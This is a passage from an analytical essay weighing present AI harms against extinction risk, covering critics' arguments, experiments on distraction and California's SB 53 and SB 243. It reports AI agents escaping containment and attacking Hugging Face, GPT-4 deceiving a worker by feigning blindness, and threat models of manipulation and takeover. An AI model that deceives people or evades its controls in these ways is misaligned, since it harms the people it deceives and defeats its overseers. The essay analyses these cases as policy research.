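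Suppose a research programme would remove one five-hundredth of the risk from AI. If the risk is 10%, *D* is 1 in 5,000, which is easily enough for the research to beat the programme against present harms when the explosion is three years away. If doubts about power-seeking like Thorstad's lower the risk estimate to 1%, *D* falls to 1 in 50,000, and the programme against present harms wins for people who care mainly about those alive now. But for anyone who accepts Bostrom's original sum and counts 10¹⁶ future lives, the research still wins by a factor of more than half a million.

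## Why do others put present harms first?

Writers who put present harms first seldom answer these calculations with their own. Many doubt that people should set priorities by calculation at all, for several different reasons that are easy to confuse.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. The letter cited research by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, all of whom objected to the letter. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they liked some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that hype about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed those proposals. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds that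 the real harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations".

The four researchers made claims about what machines can do, who is suffering, and who is to blame. If powerful digital minds turn out to be real, only the claim about machines is wrong.

### Knowledge: working on what people can check

The argument from knowledge has careful advocates in four AI researchers from Google and two Canadian universities. In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, reasoned roughly as follows:

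1. Researchers have documented harms from existing AI, such as surveillance and faked videos, and have proposed remedies.
2. The unknowns grow exponentially as forecasts reach further ahead, so plans for distant AI are impractical.
3. Governments and researchers have limited money, time and attention.
4. So they should give priority to the harms they understand.

They accepted that AI might kill millions of people, but expected a flawed machine to do it, like the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, which follows instructions on a tape. They wanted some research on extinction to continue, and objected only to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

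Being able to check whether a remedy works is worth a lot. Suppose a government spends $1 million a year on each of ten remedies, and only two of them work, each saving 100 lives a year. If nobody can tell which two, the government saves 200 lives a year. If a one-year trial identifies them, it can move all $10 million to those two and save 1,000 lives a year, provided the extra money works as well as the first million. Bastani and colleagues ran a similar test in Turkey and found within a single term that one AI tutor lowered exam scores and another did not.

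The certainty of a harm is a much weaker reason to put it first. A homeowner with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing a $300,000 house to fire loses $300 a year on average. Paying $400 for insurance may be sensible even before fixing a tap that certainly drips. Richards and colleagues point out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is so unlikely. But astronomers have evidence that large strikes are rare, from tracking asteroids and studying old craters, while nobody has comparable evidence about an AI takeover.

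A better reply to the insurance comparison is that the homeowner knows the policy will pay, whereas a donor who funds research on controlling superintelligence may have no idea whether it will help. The argument from knowledge is strongest against this kind of research, because nobody can say what would reduce the later risk. It is much weaker against research on containing today's agents, because researchers can test whether an agent gets out.

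The argument does not support putting every present harm first, either. Nobody yet knows whether chatbots have raised the suicide rate, or how many office jobs AI has eliminated, so it is hard to say which remedies would work.

### How far ahead can people see?

*Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives critics of forecasting many examples of bad forecasts, most of them about early harms. Writers predicted that recommendation software would inevitably trap people in echo chambers, that targeted advertising would turn them into marionettes, and that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions on its own. Lazar thinks these writers were wrong to try to infer a technology's social effects from its internal properties. He sees the same mistake in much of the theory of existential risk from AI.

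Even so, Lazar thinks people have to look ahead, because some technologies can do serious damage before anyone has time to react. He proposes staying within the *technological horizon*, his term for the range of possible futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and the society that will use it. Within this horizon he asks conditional questions, such as how an economy that a few large platforms already dominate would change if agents could reliably carry out long tasks for their users. He expects such agents to concentrate power further. He presents this as a hazard that designers could reduce, and makes no prediction about the overall outcome.

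Lazar's best example is discrimination by software. Researchers showed early on that careless machine learning would disadvantage minorities, and they proposed ways to prevent it. Lazar credits them with keeping the damage less severe than their papers might have led one to fear. He gives no measurements, and other things may also have limited the damage. But if he is right, people who looked ahead helped reduce what is now a standard example of a present harm. One of them was Gebru, who co-wrote a 2018 paper on unequal accuracy in commercial face-analysis software.

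Lazar suspects that even radically transformative AI lies within the horizon. His two tests are whether such AI will come from systems relevantly like today's and whether the rest of the world will still look much as it does now. He answers yes to both because he sees a real chance that such AI will arrive within a decade.

Planning for the start of an intelligence explosion passes Lazar's tests, but planning for its end mostly fails them. The first AI that can do all of AI research will probably resemble the models of 2026 and run in the same companies' data centres. The thirtieth generation after it may have little in common with those models, and the world around it may have changed too.

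### Waiting for a warning

Richards and colleagues also thought it was safe to wait because people would get plenty of warning. One species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and they argued that AI could do none of these on its own. It needs people to mine metals, make chips and build power plants. It could not do without them until the economy was fully automated, and each major step toward that would be a *checkpoint* where people could intervene. Until then, they expected a superintelligence to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

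The dependence is real, and this checkpoint would give long warning because factories take years to build. But a machine that needed human workers could keep them alive and still take control permanently, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that checkpoints are of little use once a superintelligence exists, because it could make money on financial markets or manipulate people into giving it what it needs. Richards and colleagues had foreseen the manipulation and proposed treating it like phishing emails, with public education and detection software. That looks harder now than in 2023, since the experiments on political persuasion found that people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

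Checkpoints before superintelligence are more promising, but somebody has to notice them and be willing to stop. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues described also concern factories, weapons and data centres, but the most important checkpoint for an intelligence explosion is AI that does AI research. Companies could pass that checkpoint without building any robots.

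### Justice: who has a claim?

The argument from justice would hold even if people could foresee the future perfectly. Its premise is that companies and their customers are harming particular people, many of them already disadvantaged. On this view, whoever causes a harm or profits from it owes it to the victims to stop and make amends, and benefiting other people does not remove that obligation.

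Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender, a linguist, listed some of AI's victims in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which Scientific American printed in February 2024. The victims include people police arrest by mistake, patients and tenants who face discrimination, artists whose work companies took as training data, and contractors who label traumatic material for low pay. DAIR's *The Real Harms of AI Systems* adds refugees, who do this kind of work and are among the people AI harms most. It also accuses Amazon of using automated surveillance to take wages from its workers.

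Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that ideologies popular among builders of advanced AI make present harms easier to tolerate. According to TIME, they argue that followers will accept poverty and extreme inequality if doing so makes a good future even slightly more likely. This criticism applies much more to Bostrom's calculation with 10¹⁶ future lives than to one that counts only living people, in which present harms can take priority.

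In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) defend the view that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. On this view, a judge must not convict an innocent man to prevent a riot, even if the riot would kill several people.

The best reply to the argument from justice is that only those responsible for a harm owe its victims a remedy. If faulty software leads police to arrest the wrong man, the police and the software company owe him one, however serious the world's other problems are. A foundation that had no part in the arrest is choosing which strangers to help, and it still has to decide where its money will do the most good. Justice is therefore a strong reason for courts to make companies pay, but a weaker reason for an uninvolved donor to choose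 one cause over another.

Living people arguably also have a right not to have others gamble with their lives. A company that knowingly exposed everyone to a 1% risk of death would wrong eight billion living people, even if the disaster never came. As a matter of justice, today's victims have a stronger claim than people who may never exist, but it is less clear that they have a stronger claim than everyone else alive.

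### Accountability: who is to blame?

Another argument is that talking as if machines were the danger obscures the responsibility of the companies that decide what to build and sell. When their executives warn that AI might one day destroy humanity, the machine seems to be the one acting, and the executives look like the only people who can restrain it. Calo, a law professor, says in the magazine Undark that such warnings raise the status of the people closest to AI and suggest easier rules for them.

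Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI executives advertise a future catastrophe so that documented harms look small. He contrasts them with the tobacco and nuclear industries. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful, and decided to respond by asking for more research. The nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. Kayser-Bril doubts that AI executives ever met to agree on their approach.

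He may be right about the motive, but a motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim and doesn't show that the claim is false. Cigarette companies had an obvious motive to call their product safe, and it still took research on smokers to prove them wrong.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) repeats a famous story about GPT-4. In its version, researchers told the model to hire a human to get it past a test designed to keep out bots, but didn't tell it how. The model tricked an online worker into helping by pretending to be visually impaired. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) objects that OpenAI's published account left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test, and suggests that frightening stories are the best advertising there is. The missing prompts are a good reason to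 doubt the story, but the remark about advertising would not be enough on its own. The attack on Hugging Face is much harder to dismiss as publicity, because METR investigated it independently.

The evidence about motives is also mixed. Swoboda and colleagues mention whistleblowers who alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to fear its products would have little reason to do that. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known people warning of catastrophe, left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company.

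In the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres trace the thinking behind the effort to build general AI to the eugenics movement. They say supporters of the effort use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. This history might explain why some people in the field overlook discrimination, but it isn't evidence about whether a future machine will obey its operators.

Gebru made a better argument about engineering in a February 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Ordinary speech recognition has a defined task, so a tester can compare the transcript with what the speaker said. A chatbot accepts any input and can produce any output, so nobody can say in general what counts as working correctly. Her example was Whisper, an OpenAI model that both transcribes and translates, and that some doctors use for patient notes. It turned a remark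 about a man wearing a necklace into a claim that he had a knife and had killed people.

It is hard to hold a company to a standard if it never said what its product was for. Gebru concludes that systems without a specified purpose are "never going to be safe". That goes too far, because a hospital can define a task for a general model and test it on that task. But her argument gets stronger as models take on more kinds of work. It also resembles a central worry about superintelligence, that people cannot specify exactly what they want it to do.

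Wanting to hold AI companies accountable is not by itself a reason to put present harms first. If they are endangering everyone, they are responsible for that too. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asks them to behave like normal consumer companies by explaining their products' benefits, justifying the costs, and affirming that they do not intend to cause existential damage. Normal companies often have to do more than that. A drug company, for example, has to produce evidence that its medicine is safe, and cannot rely on its good intentions.

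### Institutions for whatever happens

AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects superintelligence as the "sole focus" of policy. One reason, according to Loi and colleagues, is that people who assume superintelligence is coming ask only how to give it the right goals, and stop asking which systems they want and who should build them. Another is that the probabilities in the debate are experts' personal judgements, unlike the frequencies people can observe by flipping a coin many times. They add that multiplying such a judgement by a vast number of future lives makes it look far more rigorous than it is.

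They also suspect that these calculations favour dangers with short, simple chains of causes, though they admit that showing this bias would take empirical research. In their example of a longer chain, human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and nobody can then deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as AI with the wrong goals.

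They want to build institutions that can cope with "whatever future arrives", starting with the AI people already use. AlgorithmWatch develops methods for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. It also tested chatbots' safeguards against misinformation before elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that the safeguards failed to recognise and protect regional candidates.

This argument does not depend on a forecast. A regulator that knows how to inspect an AI company will be useful even if there is never an intelligence explosion, and more useful if there is one in two years. Its staff can learn the job only by inspecting systems that exist. This is therefore the best of the four arguments for starting with present harms, at least for a government.

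This argument has weaknesses. Few people treat superintelligence as the sole focus. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whom Loi and colleagues quote as an example of the thinking they oppose, also want preparation for many other dangers. Calling two routes to collapse comparably plausible is also a judgement about probability, even without a number, and every budget implies such a judgement.

Institutions built for present harms may not work against later ones, either. An agency that takes two years to investigate a biased hiring tool would be little help against AI development in which each generation takes 11 days. It would need powers to act quickly and staff who understand how AI agents escape, and it will not gain these by investigating hiring tools.

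### Which dismissals have aged badly?

Some critics supported these arguments with claims about what AI could not do, and several of those claims were wrong by late 2026.

| Critics | What they said | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Bender, 2023–24 | Language models cannot reason, and reports that they solve new problems are junk science | Models solve new problems. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws |
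| Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023 | Machines with "human-competitive intelligence" are imaginary | They exist for many tasks. The best public models succeed half the time at tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours |
| Brookings, 2025 | Agents are not close to doing AI research even at a technician's level | A model chose experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 experts |
| Richards and colleagues, 2023 | A fully automated economy is a long way off | There is still no such economy |

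Hanna and Bender thought nobody could test whether models solved new problems, because OpenAI kept its training data secret. But researchers can test this by giving a model a problem whose answer nobody knows and then checking the model's answer. Whether the model understands what it is doing is a separate question, and a hospital whose software has one of those flaws does not have to settle it first. Hanna and Bender also dismissed all-powerful machines going rogue as a fantasy. No machine is all-powerful, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face went rogue on a small scale.

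This undermines the case for waiting, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely. The Brookings commentary argued for addressing existential risk later because there was "still plenty of time", but it also said that safety measures would become necessary as AI approached general intelligence. By that reasoning, some of the safety work should now happen sooner.

Improvements in chatbots don't much affect the other arguments. A wrongful arrest is just as wrong as before, and companies are still responsible for what they sell. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) says her side's case is mainly about the industry's political economy and about rules for data and labour. She rejects the idea that critics must help companies test their systems' capabilities.

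That is a reasonable way to divide up the work, but somebody has to test what AI can do, because the right remedy often depends on it. In Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Muldowney (2025) criticised a Senate committee report that used ChatGPT to predict that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. Her article, *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, complained that the committee had not spoken to any workers who faced losing their jobs. She was right to want their evidence. But if a chatbot has replaced workers and can't do their job, a union may be able to win the jobs back, whereas if it can, the workers are more likely to need income and training for other work.

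## Do the two causes compete for attention, money and law?

The distraction argument combines a factual claim, that warnings about extinction draw attention and money away from present harms, with a judgement that the attention and money should have stayed where they were. The judgement depends on how large each danger is, since it would be right to send a fire engine from a burning shed to a burning hospital. Researchers can test the factual claim without first deciding how large the dangers are.

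### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from articles, interviews and blog posts, because few scholars had set it out in full. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate the debate about AI policy and call for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
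4. Politicians write laws about future AI.

A further premise says that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. They thought it also explained why more people began to worry about extinction. They found little sign that companies could ignore present harms. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Google took the feature offline.

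The argument depends mostly on the further premise. All four effects could be real without reducing attention to present harms if interest in one danger of AI spreads to others. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that attention is always zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. Their evidence is mostly a handful of examples, and one of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter.

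Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes how warnings about extinction could either reduce or increase funding for AI ethics (work on present harms). Suppose the warnings bring AI safety (work on existential risk) an extra $100 million, of which $30 million would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. If the warnings also prompt new donors to give AI ethics $20 million, AI ethics loses $10 million overall. If the new donors give $50 million, it gains $20 million. We need evidence to tell which case is closer to the truth.

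### What headlines about extinction do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

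The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
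|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and Hoes and Gilardi corrected it for the large number of tests they ran. Six of the seven ratings rose, though only one rise is clearly more than chance. The exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. The p-value for that drop was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi found a slight rise when they asked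 4,800 new people the same question in the third experiment. A calculation from that experiment's figures suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, took this result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments don't prove that. Participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a senator with one free hour or a foundation with one grant left has to choose between them. Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through years of coverage. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, announced more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

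*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Politicians would also have less reason to act on bias if voters stopped caring about it, but Hoes and Gilardi's findings make that kind of distraction look unlikely.

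Talking about present harms may even be the better way to get people to care about AI risk in general. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. It reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 people, concern about AI rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. If this is right, campaigners who care only about extinction have a practical reason to talk about chatbots and lost work.

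### Attention and money after the warnings of 2023

The spring of 2023 was a rough natural experiment. Within three months, OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its letter, Hinton left Google, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If attention to one cause came at the expense of the other, interest in present harms should have fallen soon afterwards.

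Attention to less speculative harms mostly rose after the warnings. Of 14 Google search topics connected with these harms, some of them prominent critics and their organisations, 11 attracted more searches than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were among those that rose, and "lethal autonomous weapons" was among the three that fell. Interest in AI as a whole was growing, which could explain the rises. A simple statistical model that allows for this links interest in existential risk to more searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and to fewer for copyright and AI ethics. It shows no clear link for the other ten topics. On Twitter, critics such as Bender and Narayanan gained followers faster during and after the warnings than before.

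Policymakers also kept addressing present harms rather than shifting their focus to extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

Grants to critics also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's grants to DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they did not say over how many years.

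Environmentalism is a looser comparison. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but climate change gets far more headlines. Richer countries have still cleaned up their air, and many began to worry about the climate only after they had made progress on pollution. But they might have cleaned it up faster if campaigners had talked only about air pollution.

None of these records can show what would have happened if nobody had warned about extinction. Suppose that funding for present harms rose from $100 million to $150 million, but would have reached $170 million without the warnings. The warnings would then have cost the field $20 million even though its funding grew by half. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so awards made in 2023 can rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow shift since then.

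By Thorstad's account, the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million. That is about three times what the ten philanthropies promised together, but it means work on present harms lost money only if the institute's donors would otherwise have funded that work. Foundations could help settle this by publishing which applications they turned down and what they funded instead.

Häggström thinks the records point quite clearly to a large net gain for AI ethics during 2023, though he admits that other causes prevent any strong conclusion. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on AI ethics problems. This evidence makes a large distraction effect improbable, at least in 2023, but a small one could easily have gone undetected.

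### When the agendas did collide

The critics' best case is the summit on AI safety that the British government held in November 2023. Of its four round tables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and automation. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by noting that climate summits don't spend much time on habitat loss. That is fair, but ministers have a fixed amount of time at a summit, so a round table on one subject takes the place of one on another.

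The House of Lords has since sided with the critics. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The same paper argues that the debate as a whole neglects the global South, where misinformation had already done damage before large language models existed, for example in Kenya.

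In 2024 the cause of existential risk suffered a defeat in California. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill against catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The same year he signed several bills against deepfakes. One of his reasons for the veto was that SB 1047 ignored smaller, specialised models that might prove just as disruptive. He also said that it would burden the state's AI companies, so it is hard to tell how much the bill's neglect of other risks influenced his decision.

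### California passes both kinds of law

The next year California took up both causes again. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI. Two weeks later Newsom signed the legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, on companion chatbots.

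| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in California |
| Harm in view | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage | Suicide and self-harm, mistaking a chatbot for a person, sexual material for minors |
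| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Tell users who might be misled that the chatbot is AI, keep a suicide protocol, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 |
| Enforcement of these duties | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

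SB 243 and SB 53 hardly compete even for officials' time, because different offices receive the reports and private citizens can enforce SB 243. SB 243, which covers present harms, could also cost a company as much as SB 53. If an operator violated SB 243 once for each of 1,000 users and injured them all, it would owe them at least $1 million, which is the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

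Both laws have large gaps. Under SB 53, only a single incident can be a catastrophe, so 60 suicides spread over a year would not qualify. The law might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face either, because loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI would still have had to report it if the agents had used deception to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but people could easily disagree about whether they did.

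These gaps result partly from business pressure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, says legislators answered opponents' concerns by removing independent audits and whistleblower protection for contractors, and by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The opponents it lists are business groups. The supporters include the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory, but also trade unions, Oakland Privacy and Mothers Against Media Addiction. SB 243 was also narrowed. An earlier version, analysed by the same committee, would have required chatbots to remind *every* user every three hours that they were not human.

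In California, the main contest over SB 53 was between industry and an alliance of both causes. The legislature also had room for other AI bills, since the state enacted more than a dozen AI laws that session, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Lawmakers dealt with two kinds of AI risk in separate laws within a fortnight, which is evidence against the view that they can handle only one at a time. But this is one legislature in one year, and either law might have been stronger without the other.

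### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

The coalition behind SB 53 resembles the *incompletely theorized agreement* that Stix and Maas had proposed in *Bridging the Gap*, an idea they borrowed from constitutional law. People make such an agreement when they support the same measure for different reasons and leave the dispute about reasons for later. It is useful when the problem is urgent and the dispute looks impossible to resolve soon. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, agreed on a list of rights without a shared theory of where rights come from.

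Stix and Maas support their proposal with historical cases. A public quarrel between the nanotechnology experts Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 reduced their field to a caricature, and its members missed a chance to influence policy. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, stayed in contact with Soviet colleagues, and helped to prepare the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. These cases make it plausible that unity works, but a few chosen examples can't show that it usually does.

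Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far the agreement extends, and that they can end a useful argument too early. The worst outcome is an agreement on something vague, such as "responsible AI", that everyone can sign because it requires no action. SB 53 avoids that fault by requiring companies to report an incident within 15 days, so it is clear whether they have complied.

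Another approach is to assess a risk separately from the politics of talking about it. Whether AI could escape human control is a different question from whether AI companies profit from the fear. Risk managers place each danger on a grid of likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company can plan this way for next month's spills and for a future without fossil fuels, and need not treat either plan as a distraction from the other.

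The grid can mislead when one of the dangers is extinction. Suppose planners score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Chatbot dependence might score 5 × 2 = 10 and extinction 1 × 5 = 5, so dependence looks twice as important. But if a likelihood score of 1 means a chance of one in 1,000, extinction would kill eight million people on average, which no five-point scale can express. Some critics would refuse to fill in the grid. They think choosing which risks to measure is already political, and that treating extinction as an ordinary entry gives people who promote concern about it the standing they want.

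Häggström wants the ethics and safety sides to form an alliance, not just a truce. He says he sympathizes more with the safety side, and reports that complaints about stolen attention come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He explains the quarrel partly by adding a third group, the *accelerationists*, who think the greatest danger is that regulation will slow AI down. Any two of the three groups can team up against the third. In a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together that existential risk from AI isn't real. Häggström thinks ethics and safety are the natural allies, because both want companies to proceed with caution.

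Torres, Gebru's co-author, disagrees, arguing that the safety movement and the accelerationists grew from the same ideologies, and that safety researchers will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe they can control it. Häggström concedes that there are signs of this, since the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement and kept racing. But the two sides can work together for a particular law without trusting what the other will want ten years later. Häggström also advises his own side to talk less about unborn generations and more about the danger to everyone alive now, which people in AI ethics have no philosophical reason to dismiss.

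### Which measures serve both sides?

Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who pointed out in 2022 that companies could not reliably stop their chatbots from producing racist slurs. Alexander said that people who feared murderous machines should worry about the same lack of control. Where two harms share a cause like this, one measure may reduce both, though other measures reduce only one.

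| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inspection of AI models | Finds bias and weak suicide safeguards | Finds agents that deceive or escape |
| Protection for any employee who reports a danger | Exposes products that hurt users | Exposes failures of containment |
| Limits on military AI | Protects civilians from machine errors | Keeps weapons away from systems that might go wrong |
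| Rules against covert manipulation by AI | Protect voters and consumers | Make it harder for AI to recruit human helpers |
| Break reminders for minors | Direct | Hardly any |
| Payment to artists for training data | Direct | Hardly any |
| A wait before a stronger model helps to build the next, as Amodei proposes | Hardly any | Direct |

The wording of a law can make a measure that could serve both causes serve only one. The new whistleblower protection in SB 53 covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. An engineer who learns that a chatbot is encouraging teenagers to harm themselves would have to rely on older laws. Extending the protection to all staff and all serious dangers would serve both causes and need few extra officials.

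Sharing an inspectorate could save more. Suppose inspectors need 40 days to get access to a company's systems and learn how they work, and a government can pay for 100 days. If it split the days equally between a team testing for bias and a team testing for loss of control, each would have 10 days left for testing. A single team would have 60 days left, or 30 for each problem. Under these assumptions, sharing would triple the testing for each problem.

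The two causes can conflict over whether developers should publish their models, and no compromise fully removes that conflict. Many critics of AI companies want developers to publish their models in full, so that outsiders can study them and a few firms don't control the technology. Many people who fear catastrophe want developers to guard the most capable models closely, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. Inspectors with full access could provide outside scrutiny without publication, but the same few companies would still control the models and the power that comes with them.

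## Could early harms decide how an intelligence explosion goes?

Dividing a budget between present harms and loss of control assumes that money spent on one does little for the other. That is wrong if harms before an intelligence explosion change how it turns out. Protecting public debate today might then also lower the chance of a takeover, possibly for less money than working on takeovers directly.

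Ord calls something an *existential risk factor* if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to develop new biological weapons. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applied the idea to AI that already existed. In one of its causal chains, recommendation software spreads false claims about vaccines, fewer people get vaccinated, and the next pandemic kills more people than it would have. Most of the chains end in pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. The paper says much less about advanced AI with the wrong goals, mainly that an arms race could tempt companies and states to skimp on safety. It makes it plausible that today's AI raises existential risk in general, but gives little reason to think that today's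 AI would affect how an intelligence explosion goes.

### The point of no return

An early harm can do its damage long before anyone builds superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is the *point of no return*, when people who want to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it much. He gave three examples in which the takeover itself could still be years away. A company might have a superhuman AI safely contained when nobody knows how to give it the right goals and rivals will soon release their own. Weaker AI systems might earn so much money throughout the economy that slowing AI development becomes politically impossible. Persuasive AI might make politics so tribal that no government takes the danger seriously.

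This idea implies earlier deadlines. Suppose machines will take over in 2034 unless people prevent it by 2030. A course for AI inspectors that produces its first graduates in 2031 would be a year too late, even though they would graduate three years before the takeover.

Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose their influence gradually and might already have begun to. His definition also depends on who is trying to change things, because it refers to "we AI risk reducers". A small community of researchers could lose its influence while a government that noticed the danger late still had plenty.

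### From persuasion to bad decisions

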